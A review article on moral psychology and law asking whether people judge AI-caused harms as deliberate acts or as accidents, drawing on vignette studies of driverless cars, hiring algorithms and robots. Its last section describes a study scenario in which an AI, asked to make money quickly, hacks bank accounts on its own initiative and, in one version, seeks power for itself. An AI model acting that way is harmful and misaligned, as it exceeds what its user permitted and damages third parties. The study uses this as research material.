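# Whether harms caused by AI are judged as agentic acts or as accidents

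## What it means to judge a harm as an act or as an accident

Moral psychologists distinguish harms that somebody did from harms that merely happened, and the law draws a similar line. If a man breaks someone's arm by shoving them, people want to know why he did it, but if he stumbled into them, people only want to know whether he was looking where he was going. Harms that involve artificial intelligence (AI) are hard to classify this way. An AI system is a manufactured product and can break like one, but it also drives, advises and carries out tasks without anyone directing each step, so its failures can look like actions. Staff at a company also decided to build and sell it.

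Suppose a driverless car turns across a pedestrian crossing on a wet night and kills a woman walking across. A bystander tells the police that the car saw her and chose to go. An engineer says that a sensor failed. Her family's lawyer says that the company put the car on the road before it was ready.

The bystander judges the death as an act, something an agent did, so the car's goals, knowledge and choices matter: what it was trying to achieve, what it had detected and whether it had a safe alternative. The engineer judges it as an accident and doesn't need to ask about goals, only about how bad the harm was, what caused it and whether anything could have prevented it. The lawyer judges it as company conduct, the result of choices by the people who built, sold or ran the car, and will ask for test records, internal warnings and the date managers approved the launch.

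The same evidence can mean different things to each of them. Suppose the car's log shows that its software labelled the woman a pedestrian two seconds before the impact. The bystander takes this as proof that the car knew she was there, which is highly damning. The engineer concludes that the sensor worked and looks for a fault in the braking software. The lawyer wants to know whether earlier logs showed the same thing, and who had read them. People can also accept more than one description, since a hasty launch is compatible with both a failed sensor and a bad choice by the software.

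Real deaths are usually harder to classify as an act or an accident. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) reports the death of a 71-year-old pedestrian killed by a car whose "Full Self-Driving" mode requires a human supervisor, who could also be blamed. Experiments and observation can show how people describe such a death, but how they should describe it is a question for ethics and law. Answering one question does not settle the other.

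### The Path Model of Blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out in full the Path Model of Blame, an influential account of how people get from a bad event to a judgment of someone. Blame is a judgment of an agent, whereas calling a death terrible is a judgment of an event. Blame also needs a warrant. People can say that something is just wrong without giving a reason, but if they say that a man deserves blame, they are expected to be able to name one. Anger differs from blame because it can be directed at things that aren't agents, such as the weather.

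An observer first notices that an event has violated a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, the observer may feel grief or anger but has no one to blame. If an agent did, the observer asks whether the agent caused the event intentionally. For an intentional harm, the observer considers the agent's reasons, and blames the agent lightly if they justify the act and heavily if they do not. For an unintentional harm, the observer asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it, and then whether the agent had the capacity to, which covers both foreseeing the harm and being physically able to stop it. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) earlier described this as a step model because each stage builds on the one before.

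In the case of the woman on the crossing, a norm was plainly violated, but it is harder to say whether an agent caused the harm. The car moved by itself and reacted to its surroundings, and even infants use such features to pick out agents. According to Malle and colleagues, however, an agent is eligible for blame only if the norm applies to it and it can understand norms, remember them and intentionally adjust its behaviour to them. Infants do not meet these conditions, and many people would presumably say that a car does not either. Observers who rule out the car may look to the company instead, just as people quickly look for the owner when a dog bites a child in the park, which is one of the paper's examples.

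Suppose the observer accepts the car as an agent. Adults' ordinary concept of intentional action has five components (desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness), and the bystander's remark implies at least awareness and intention. The observer then considers the car's reasons. Going because a lorry was about to crush it with three passengers aboard may justify the act, but going to save four seconds makes it worse.

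On the engineer's account there is no intention, so the observer next asks who had an obligation to prevent the harm. This is usually quick to settle. Malle and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian killed in traffic, where everybody knows at once that drivers must prevent such things. It is less obvious who holds that obligation when the car has no driver. The judgment then depends mostly on capacity. A car with a failed sensor could not have foreseen the collision, but a company that could have fitted a second sensor had the means to prevent it. Both kinds of judgment apply to the company. Its managers launched the car on purpose, so people can ask for their reasons, but they did not mean anyone to die, so people can also ask what they should and could have done about the risk.

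The evidence for the model is decent, though the most direct tests come from the laboratory that proposed it. Participants who read about a bad event and could ask questions tended to ask about cause, then intention, then reasons. The pattern held when experimenters offered pieces of information and gave participants only two seconds to accept or refuse each. In another experiment, participants read that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be unintentional, and rated his blame. They were slower to revise the rating when they then learned of a reason he had for doing it than when they learned whether he could have prevented it. This is what we would expect if learning of a reason makes people reconsider whether the harm was intentional. The pattern was less clear for unintentional harms, where people asked about prevention but also about background details and the part other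 individuals had played.

Some evidence on negligent harm goes against the model. *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (Mandel, 2009) found that only ratings of causal impact predicted blame, although theories of blame also give a role to foreseeability and control. The study covered one case, but many AI harms would be of the same type. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* (Spellman) argues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other. Someone who already resents the company might then see its launch decision as a larger cause of the death. The model is still a good list of what people look for, but it is less certain that it shows the order in which they find it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the model to mock jurors.

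The word "accident" covers both blameless mishaps and careless ones. *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* describes a proposal to separate true accidents, whose outcomes are beyond the agent's control, from negligent accidents, which the agent could have prevented. Ordinary usage seems to lean towards the careless kind. In *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, most people asked to invent stories of unintentional acts wrote about accidents and made the character inattentive or short of control. For example, Paul reads a newspaper while crossing the road and knocks somebody over. When a self-driving car kills someone at a crossing, the death is a blameless mishap if a stone smashed the car's sensor a second earlier, but a careless one if technicians had ignored the sensor's fault warnings for a week. A finding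 that people see AI harms as accidents therefore doesn't show whether they think anybody is at fault.

Outcomes also seem to matter more when a harm is unintentional. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* reports a larger effect of outcome in these cases than in intentional ones, so two identical sensor failures may draw very different blame if one kills someone and the other dents a bollard.

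### What sort of mind people see in a machine

Whether people see a car as an agent depends partly on what kind of mind they think it has. Psychologists call such judgments mind perception. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 surveys in which people compared thirteen characters, mostly on mental capacities such as feeling pain. The characters included an infant, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation. One was experience, which covers capacities to feel, such as hunger, fear and pleasure, and the other was agency, which covers capacities such as planning, memory and self-control.

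Agency and experience went with different moral judgments. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and only weakly with experience (0.22). When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated much more with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). People would thus think a machine that scores high on agency and low on experience deserves punishment, while seeing it as barely able to suffer from it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that crediting a system with agency does not imply crediting it with feelings or welfare.

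People rate AI systems higher on agency than on experience, but still far below an adult human on agency. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 US adults rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities from 0 to 100. The AI systems' agency ratings ranged from 22 for a robot puppy to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, while an adult human was rated 94. The AI systems' experience ratings ranged from 5 to 17. These ratings predate the latest AI agents, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that perceptions of machine minds shift with role and context.

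Participants also rated moral agency, meaning how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored 55, the highest of the AI systems, about level with a chimpanzee and well below a corporation. Cicero, which participants thought was the most capable of planning, scored near the bottom. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the harm a system could do may explain this. If so, some of people's readiness to hold a car responsible comes from the damage it could do rather than from any mind they see in it. Across the AI systems, perceived experience predicted moral agency about as well as perceived agency did, a less clear split than in the 2007 survey, and together they explained only 11% of the variation.

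Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, go further and doubt that people divide mental life into these two parts. They allow that the scheme may capture how people tell one kind of being from another, which is the part needed to compare a car with a human driver.

### Three questions that studies often mix

What kind of event people think occurred, how harshly they judge it, and whom they blame are separate questions. Someone who thinks a self-driving car merely malfunctioned can still be appalled and blame the company entirely, while another person might believe the car made a choice and not be troubled by it. A low blame score for a machine therefore does not show that people saw an accident.

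How harshly people judge a harm can mean how wrong they think the action was or how much blame they think is deserved. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an experiment about Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class. Different versions varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she thought she would, and whether she did. Ratings of blame depended on all three, while ratings of wrongness depended on what Jenny wanted and believed and hardly changed with the burn. People who agree about a death may therefore give a mild answer when researchers ask how wrong the car's action was and a severe one when researchers ask how much blame the car deserves. Malle and colleagues left "responsibility" out of their model as "a hopelessly equivocal concept" that can mean cause, duty, intention or simply blame.

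Whom a study asks participants to blame matters as much. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 participants and measured blame for the AI system, its designers and its users separately. When the system gave a plainly discriminatory explanation for its decision, blame rose for the designers and users but not for the machine. The researchers would have missed this increase if they had asked only about the machine. They also left "blame" undefined to collect lay intuitions, so two participants with the same score may have meant different things by it.

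### What a vignette experiment can show

Most of this research rests on vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented case, with details that researchers vary at random, and rate blame or wrongness. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz describe a runaway train in a coal mine that will kill four miners unless a repairman, a repair robot or an AI switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one. The 633 participants in the first experiment each read about one agent and one decision, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and marked on a slider how much blame the agent deserved. The great strength of this method is that participants are assigned versions at random, so a reliable difference between groups must come from what the researchers changed. It also lets researchers study life-and-death decisions, which they could not stage in a live experiment.

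The results can depend on the pictures and wording used. In three studies, people blamed a robot more for leaving the train alone than for switching it, the reverse of how they judged a human, but only when the pictures showed a mechanical-looking robot rather than a humanoid one. Earlier work from the same laboratory had shown that wording that stresses the victims' plight can also remove the difference. The mine story also uses the word "decides" for the robot, so readers who accept that wording have accepted that the robot acted before they give any rating. Such a vignette can measure how harshly people judge a machine's decision, but it cannot show whether they would have seen a decision without that wording.

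The effect of outcome on blame also depends on how many versions of a case each person sees. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, the effect fell by half when the same people judged several versions instead of just one, which is all that newspaper readers and jurors see.

Critics have also objected to the sacrificial dilemmas, or trolley problems, on which the mine story draws. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) want psychologists to use more realistic material, and *Revisiting external validity* adds that variants of the trolley problem usually differ in several ways at once, which makes them hard to compare. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, participants had to choose whether one mouse or five would get an electric shock, without knowing that the shocks were fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. This is a smaller problem for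 studies of blame, since people who blame a car company are judging a story rather than choosing whom to shock.

A bigger gap is that a vignette makes clear what happened, whereas real reports may not. According to the headline of CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a man in Dallas hit a driverless taxi after another car hit him, but according to the label on the accompanying video, both vehicles hit him.

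### Terms of liability

Courts have their own terms for these distinctions. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for a harm without proof of carelessness or intent. Vicarious liability makes one party, such as an employer, liable for the wrongs of another who acts on its behalf.

The test for negligence resembles the Path Model's questions about obligation and capacity, and it fits careless accidents. Strict liability can also cover blameless accidents, since a claimant need not show that anyone did anything wrong. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer, which is awkward when the supposed wrongdoer is a car. Nguyen and colleagues explain that under current American tort law, an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant, bear fault or compensate a victim. A juror who is sure that the car chose to go would therefore have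 to assign the fault to a person or a company, or find no one at fault.

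## The view that AI harms are judged by their outcome, like malfunctions

On one view, people judge harm caused by an AI system by the amount of damage, much as they would if a washing machine flooded a kitchen. They don't think a machine can mean any harm, so they don't consider its reasons. The low agency ratings that people give AI systems fit this view. So does the Path Model, in which an observer weighs reasons only after deciding that an act was intentional.

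People excuse humans for harm they didn't intend and blame them more for malice. If this view is right, people do neither for machines, because they don't think machines intend anything. They would therefore judge machines more harshly than humans for accidents and less harshly for deliberate wrongs.

### How people scored human and machine actions

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) compared people's judgments of humans and machines in more than 80 short scenarios. The participants were 5,904 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read seven or eight scenarios, either all with human actors or all with mach, and 150 to 200 people rated each version. In one scenario, a human driver or an autonomous excavator digs through a grave on a building site without noticing it. Participants rated how harmful, how intentional,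 and how morally wrong or right the action was. They judged the same digging to be more harmful and more wrong when the autonomous excavator did it.

To look for a pattern across scenarios, the researchers put the answers on scales from 0 to 1. Harm and intention ran from "not at all" to "extremely", and wrongness ran from "extremely right" to "extremely wrong", with 0.5 as neutral. They then fitted a formula to more than 27,000 individual responses, once for humans and once for machines. Leaving out the constant and the error term, it reads:

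W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃(H × I)

W is wrongness, H is harm and I is intention. B₁ is how much harm counts when people see no intention, and B₃ is how much more it counts as intention rises. The last term multiplies harm by intention, so it is zero when either is zero.

Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes", though they call this a simplification. In judgments of wrongness, harm alone had a weight of 0.345 for machines and 0.182 for humans. When people see no intention, extra harm therefore makes a machine's action look worse at nearly twice the rate of a human's. Harm multiplied by intention had a weight of 0.303 for machines and 0.513 for humans. If an act is extremely harmful, going from no intention to full intention raises its judged wrongness by 0.35 for a human but only about 0.14 for a machine.

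This is quite a strong simplification. Harm alone explained over 40% of the variation in wrongness for both humans and machines. The full formula, which also included intention, raised this to 48% for humans and 43% for machines. People therefore care a great deal about outcomes whoever acts, and the difference is in how much intention adds. The researchers also admit to making a "heroic assumption" by using ratings of harm and intention to predict wrongness, although changing the actor from a human to a machine had changed those ratings too.

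Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, repeated the exercise with 625 British participants and nine scenarios, eight of them from the book. They found mostly the same differences, but the differences were smaller.

| Study | Actor | Harm | Intention | Harm × intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidalgo and colleagues | Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
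| Hidalgo and colleagues | Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Machine | 0.334 | 0.216 | 0.158 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 |

The negative weights on intention in the American data probably reflect the good deeds among the scenarios, which people admire more when they are intended. In the British data, intention by itself makes an action look worse, for machines as well as humans. At the median ratings (0.4 for harm and 0.2 for intention), the slope of wrongness on intention is 0.46 for a human and 0.28 for a machine. The machine's slope is clearly smaller but well above zero, so people seem to give less weight to a machine's intentions, not ignore them. Some of the British participants had read that the machine was good at planning, which made their judgments more like judgments of humans.

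### Why accidents and deliberate wrongs come out differently

With the British figures, the same formula can give a machine a higher wrongness score than a human in one case and a lower score in another. For a serious harm, rated 0.8, that people see as wholly unintended, the score is 0.47 if a machine caused it and 0.32 if a human did. If people see the same harm as fully intentional, the scores rise to 0.81 for the machine and 0.88 for the human. Perceived intent therefore changes the machine's score less than the human's.

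In one of the book's scenarios, a tsunami is heading for a town of 10,000 people. The politician or algorithm in charge can either save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. When the attempt to save everyone failed, participants rated the algorithm's decision as more harmful and less moral than the politician's, even though they saw the two as equally intentional. They also rated the politician more favorably when the attempt succeeded. When the safe option was chosen, the moral ratings were about equal. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people credit the politician with trying to do the right thing but see an algorithm that fails as defective. Versions with a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

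The pattern reverses in a scenario where a household's cleaner, human or robot, wipes the bathroom floor with an old national flag and throws it away. Participants saw strong intention in the human cleaner and judged the human's action as worse than the robot's. They also liked the human less than the robot, which was rare. Participants judged humans more harshly for biased hiring and university admissions too, though the differences in moral judgment were small.

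This is partly because people tend to see either a lot of intention in a human's action or very little, while their ratings of machines cluster in between. They therefore excuse a human almost completely for an accident, but a machine only partly. In a few accidents, including the one involving the excavator, participants rated the machine's action as slightly more intentional than the human's. This counts against the view that people judge AI harms like a washing machine's malfunctions, because people who saw no intention in machines would not rate them this way.

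The type of harm may also matter, apart from intention. The two are hard to separate because most of the accidents in the book involve physical danger and many of the deliberate wrongs involve unfairness. In one scenario that helps separate them a little, a police officer, human or AI, goes ahead with an ambush of a drug cartel in a place full of bystanders, and civilians die in the shoot-out. People rated this as very harmful and very wrong, like the hiring cases, but here they judged the machine more harshly than the human. Hidalgo and colleagues report that differences in perceived intention mostly explain why people judge humans more harshly for unfairness, but not why they judge machines more harshly for physical harm.

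Something else must then be making people strict with machines when someone could be physically hurt. One possible reason is that people expect machines to be more competent than humans. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo remarks that people tend to compare AI with perfection rather than with a human doing the same thing. A participant who reads only about the algorithm in the tsunami story might well wonder why it didn't evacuate everyone, and forget that a politician could fail too.

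The outcome principle has also been used to explain why people want machines to sacrifice one person to save several, but Hidalgo and colleagues' own data on this are weak. They gave 711 people a dilemma in which either a repairman or a robot could divert a runaway train in a coal mine. Of those who judged the robot, 21% said diverting the train was wrong and 27% said not diverting it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the repairman, both figures were 31%.

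### The algorithmic outrage deficit

Hiring discrimination allows a closer look at the deliberate wrongs, because the same decision can come from prejudice or from a pattern in old data. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies on it in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In the typical story, a technology company hires almost no women as software engineers. An audit finds that a human resources specialist, or a self-learning algorithm, systematically gave women lower star ratings than men in the first round of screening. The researchers based the story on a screening tool that Amazon built and then scrapped.

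People were less outraged when the algorithm caused the harm, a pattern Bigman and colleagues call the algorithmic outrage deficit. The table gives the main results. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| People recruited | What they rated | Human | Algorithm | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 US adults | Prejudiced motive (0–100) | 72 | 54 | 0.69 |
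| 804 US adults | Moral outrage (0–100) | 73 | 61 | 0.42 |
| 206 Norwegian technology workers | Moral outrage (1–7) | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.34 |
| 240 men in the US and Canada | Company's liability (0–100) | 67 | 49 | 0.61 |

The deficit is fairly robust. Results from the first 240 participants in the American outrage study were inconclusive, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more and found the effect in the larger sample. Five further studies, covering race and age as well as gender, also found it, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from a sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, so the effect among the general public may be modest. Among the Norwegian workers, the gap was larger for those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain it.

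Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less angry when an algorithm discriminates because they see it as less prejudiced than a person. In the study of 804 Americans, whether a human or an algorithm had done the screening made no further difference to outrage once the researchers accounted for perceived prejudice. This held even when they also accounted for perceived intention. People can do the same thing intentionally for different reasons. A recruiter might mark women down on purpose because a manager ordered it, or out of dislike for women.

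Such an analysis shows only that the ratings are correlated, so the researchers also tried to change the perceived motive. They told some participants that the algorithm came from a firm known for being hostile to women. Outrage in this group was 5.83 on a seven-point scale, about the same as the 5.85 for a human. Outrage was only 4.96 when the algorithm came from a firm that women had founded and that paid both sexes equally, although the discrimination was the same in each case. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have been angry at the sexist firm, but people who cared only about the damage would have ignored who programmed the algorithm.

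In another experiment, however, participants who read about an algorithm with humanlike tastes and opinions rated it as more prejudiced than participants who read about a mathematical tool did (60 against 46 out of 100), but both groups were equally outraged, at 52. The researchers suspect that a humanlike description also makes people more forgiving. So people may not get angrier with a machine just because they see a motive in it.

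Judgments also depend on whether people are rating the discrimination or the company. Participants in one study were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a human, even before they heard of any discrimination (24 against 11). After they heard of it, outrage rose to 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the human, which was not a reliable difference. In another study, participants who compared two companies side by side judged the one using an algorithm slightly less harshly, and also praised it less when the screening favoured women.

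The liability result is clearer but narrower. Participants read that rejected women were suing the company for intentional discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, then rated how strongly they agreed that the company was liable. Lower perceived prejudice again explained most of the gap. But the claim required proof of intent, so people who saw no prejudice had good reason to reject it. They might have answered differently under a rule based on outcomes. As Hidalgo and colleagues note, the US Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971) that discriminatory outcomes could violate Title VII regardless of the employer's intent.

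### Why people call a machine's wrongs unintended

In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) asked people for explanations as well as ratings. Ratings alone don't show what people have in mind when they deny that a machine meant something. The researchers took real encounters in which an AI had done something wrong, described by participants in earlier research, and wrote nearly identical versions with a human wrongdoer. People rated the humans' actions as more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy.

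In their explanations, participants often denied that the AI had agency, saying it was programmed and so did not intend what happened. They described the humans as either fully responsible or blameless because they had made a mistake. This matches the extremes in Hidalgo and colleagues' data fairly well. In a second study, Wilson and colleagues also showed participants the other version of the scenario, and the ratings did not change significantly, so people seem willing to stand by the difference once they notice it.

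"It was programmed" is an ambiguous excuse, though. It can mean that nobody intended the harm, as when a spreadsheet rounds a figure the wrong way, or that somebody other than the AI did, which only shifts the question to the programmer.

### When people see more prejudice in the algorithm

The outrage deficit depends on people seeing less prejudice in algorithms than in humans. Jago and Laurin (2022), in *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*, support this with seven studies on the idea that people expect algorithms to discriminate less because they think they are more accurate and less emotional. But Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found in four studies with 1,252 participants that people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way.

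This objection is serious, and rivalry between laboratories can't explain it, because Bigman worked on both projects. Surdel and colleagues presented their result as a conference poster, which is weaker evidence than eight full studies and several replications. Still, it concerns the perception that is supposed to produce the deficit. If motive drives outrage, people who see more sexism in an algorithm should be more outraged by it, and the deficit should become a surplus. The poster therefore casts more doubt on the deficit than on the claim that motive matters.

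*People see more of their biases in algorithms* also suggests that people don't simply believe machines are neutral. Participants saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their own decisions than in their own decisions, even when the two were identical. But people usually judge themselves leniently, so this doesn't show that they would see more bias in an algorithm than in another person.

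People may have no fixed idea of where an algorithm's bias comes from, which would reconcile these findings. Bigman and colleagues asked 183 people about a screening algorithm that discriminated against women. Participants agreed to a similar degree that its makers had trained it to copy past decisions, to follow the programmers' beliefs, and to decide for itself. If their views are this unsettled, a small change in the story could push them either way, which fits the effect of the programmers' reputation. Opinion may also have changed since these studies, nearly all of which were done before chatbots became widely used at the end of 2022. People who now talk to such systems daily may see them as more than a self-learning tool that awards stars.

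### Whether judging by outcome means judging as an accident

Someone who judges a harm only by its outcome ignores its cause and whether anyone could have prevented it. Both matter to someone who judges it as an accident. A death is an equally bad outcome whether it was caused by a sensor that a stone had just smashed or by one whose fault warnings technicians had ignored, but the second case is clearly the worse accident.

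Hidalgo and colleagues did not ask participants whether anyone could have prevented the harm, so their formula can't show whether people would treat the two deaths differently. To find out, researchers would have to keep the harm the same and vary what went wrong with the sensor.

Hidalgo and colleagues' results count against the idea that people treat a machine's harms as blameless mishaps. When a human driver and a driverless car swerved to avoid the same falling tree, people excused the human more readily, though both had the same excuse. The researchers suggest that people see such an accident as misfortune when a human has it and as an error when a machine does. That is close to how people think about a malfunction, where something in the product was not good enough. Participants were also keen to replace the machines with people, as one might replace a faulty appliance. But they preferred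 human workers even in the discrimination scenarios, where they judged the humans more harshly, so a general preference for people could also explain why they wanted the machines replaced.

The hiring studies support the view that AI harms are judged by their outcome less well than they first appear to. The algorithm and the human specialist excluded women in the same way, but participants' outrage depended on the motive they saw behind the low ratings. Participants seem to have asked why the algorithm rated women low, and they usually saw less prejudice in it than in a human. People don't look for a motive when a washing machine malfunctions. When they look for one in an algorithm, they may sometimes decide that it was more sexist than the human, as Surdel and colleagues' participants did.

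## The view that AI harms are judged as the acts of an agent

People who look for a motive behind an algorithm's ratings already treat it a little like a person. According to a second view of AI harms, people go much further and judge a machine as they would a human culprit.

Researchers can test this view against the first by keeping the damage the same and telling people that the machine knew what would happen, or chose it. Blame should rise if people judge the machine as an agent, and stay the same if they care only about the damage.

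### What the machine knew

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) varied what a machine knew in a story about fertiliser. Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. The season is either dry, and many people fall ill, or rainy, and nobody does. Each of 513 Americans read one of the twelve versions.

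Participants' judgments depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on anything else. They thought the action was wrong only if Jarvis knew about the pollution, and this was equally true of the employee, the company and the robot. Whether anyone fell ill had little effect on how wrong they thought it was. We would expect this if people judge a robot as an agent, and it is hard to reconcile with Hidalgo and colleagues' principle that people judge machines by their outcomes.

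Participants also attributed about as much knowledge to the robot as to the employee and the company. This is weak evidence, because they had just read that Jarvis knew. Their ratings of desire are stronger evidence, because the story didn't mention what Jarvis wanted. Few participants thought that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, but participants thought it more likely if Jarvis knew about the pollution, and they inferred this about the robot much as they did about the human.

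Blame was less even, with participants blaming the company about as much as the employee but the robot somewhat less, especially when people had fallen ill. When the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, since people usually blame humans more when the outcome is worse. Participants also rated the robot's knowledge lower than the employee's in the version where Jarvis knew and people fell ill.

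Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that serious damage makes people look for a human who is really responsible, so they excuse the robot. When nobody is hurt, people don't need a human culprit and can blame the robot freely. If this explanation is right, it is a serious problem for the view that people judge AI harms as acts, because that view would hold best where there was no harm. But the effect was small and the researchers had not predicted it, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

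### What kind of mind matters

If people judge machines as agents, they should judge a machine more like a human when they think it has more of a mind. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the description of Alice, the main character in all nine of their scenarios. Alice was either a human or one of four machines, which differed in whether they could plan and act and whether they could feel.

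The ability to plan made a clear difference. The table shows wrongness scores, from 0 to 1, for a serious harm (rated 0.8), calculated with the researchers' fitted formulas.

| How people see the harm | Machine low in agency | Machine high in agency | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly unintended | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Fully intentional | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Greater agency therefore makes people more forgiving of a machine's accidents and less forgiving of its deliberate wrongs, which is how they treat humans. Averaged over all levels of harm and intention, the gap between the machine's score and the human's was 0.068 for machines low in agency and 0.030 for those high in agency.

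The ability to feel had no reliable effect. This finding is less certain because feeling had some effect in one of the two analyses Zhang and colleagues ran, and they kept only effects that were significant in both.

Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022), in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, told 276 Americans about George, a factory robot that kills Lucy, a maintenance worker, by crushing her head. In one version, George has learned that it works faster without her and kills her on purpose. In the other, it malfunctions and fails to recognise her. Participants blamed the robot more for the deliberate killing (4.4 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale) and wanted to punish it more severely (56 against 30 out of 100). They blamed the company and the developers more than the robot in both versions, and by about the same amount whether or not the killing was deliberate.

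Participants who thought George could feel tended to blame it more, and this statistically explained part of the effect of intention, whereas perceived agency did not. This may be because the researchers measured agency by asking about abilities such as remembering things and recognising people, which a factory robot clearly has. Agency ratings were high even when George malfunctioned. The fatal story might also have suggested to readers that George had feelings, since the deliberate version ended with a remark that its remorse was unclear. But the researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment without that remark, in which George only cut Lucy's finger.

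A third version of the fatal story left George's intention open, saying only that George was somewhere it should not have been that day. Participants rated its action 3.0 out of 7 for intention, much closer to the malfunction (2.1) than to the deliberate killing (6.1). This matters for real incidents, where nobody tells people that the robot acted deliberately. People seem ready to blame a robot for a deliberate act if told it was deliberate, but they don't readily assume so. Participants still blamed George more in this version than in the malfunction version, so they didn't treat the death as a plain breakdown either.

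Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tried to make people see more of a mind in an AI. Participants read about a program that set the order in which a university's medical staff received COVID-19 vaccines and put high-status people first. Some read a version that described the program as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee and has a dog. They blamed the AI more than the other participants did, but still not much (3.0 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale).

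In another of Joo's experiments, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and participants divided 100% of the responsibility among everyone involved. Giving the AI a name, a personality and the ability to make intentional decisions raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%. Both differences were only just significant, on one-tailed tests. The drop in the company's share may also be an artefact of the method, because the shares had to add up to 100% and any increase in the AI's had to come from someone else's. In the vaccine study, where participants rated each party separately, the company's blame did not fall.

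These shares are very small for something people supposedly see as a culprit. Joo collected the data in early 2022, and people might give an AI a larger share now. The stories also described AIs that had sorted things badly, not AIs that had clearly decided to commit a crime.

### When an AI chooses the crime

In a scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user named Henry Brown asks a general-purpose AI to "generate money quickly". The AI weighs various options and decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, which costs the bank and its customers millions of dollars. British and American participants rated the AI and Brown separately, from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

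In the first study, 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses (80 against 42) and better able to foresee them (68 against 38). The most common reasons they gave for their ratings were intent and foresight (26% of responses), autonomy (20%) and the breaking of a norm (18%), which are much the same reasons people would give for blaming a human thief.

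But the AI also acted last, and people tend to blame whoever is closest to the damage. The second study controlled for this by varying who chose the hacking. About 160 participants each read one of three versions. In the first, Brown tells the AI to get the money by hacking the bank. The AI does the same hacking as before and is just as close to the losses, but participants blamed Brown more (87) than the AI (47). In the original version, where the AI chose the method, the new participants gave the AI 74 and Brown 50. The damage was the same, so the difference must come from who made the choice.

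In the remaining version, the AI chooses the goal as well. Brown only tells it about his political ambitions, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence. Participants gave the AI 73 for blame, no more than when it was trying to do what Brown had asked. This result fits poorly with the view that people judge an AI as they judge a person. On the Path Model, the AI's reasons should matter, and seeking power is surely a worse reason than trying, however clumsily, to help. People may care whether an AI chose to commit a crime but not care much why. They still gave Brown 49 for blame, although he had asked for nothing, so they may also have wanted a human to blame.

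Participants also thought the AI was less able to foresee the losses when it was obeying Brown (52) than when it had picked the method itself (69), though it carried out the same hack. They may have inferred that an AI that chooses a plan has considered its consequences. Or they may have decided how much to blame the AI and then adjusted their ratings of its foresight to match, much as Spellman argues that blame can influence judgments of cause.

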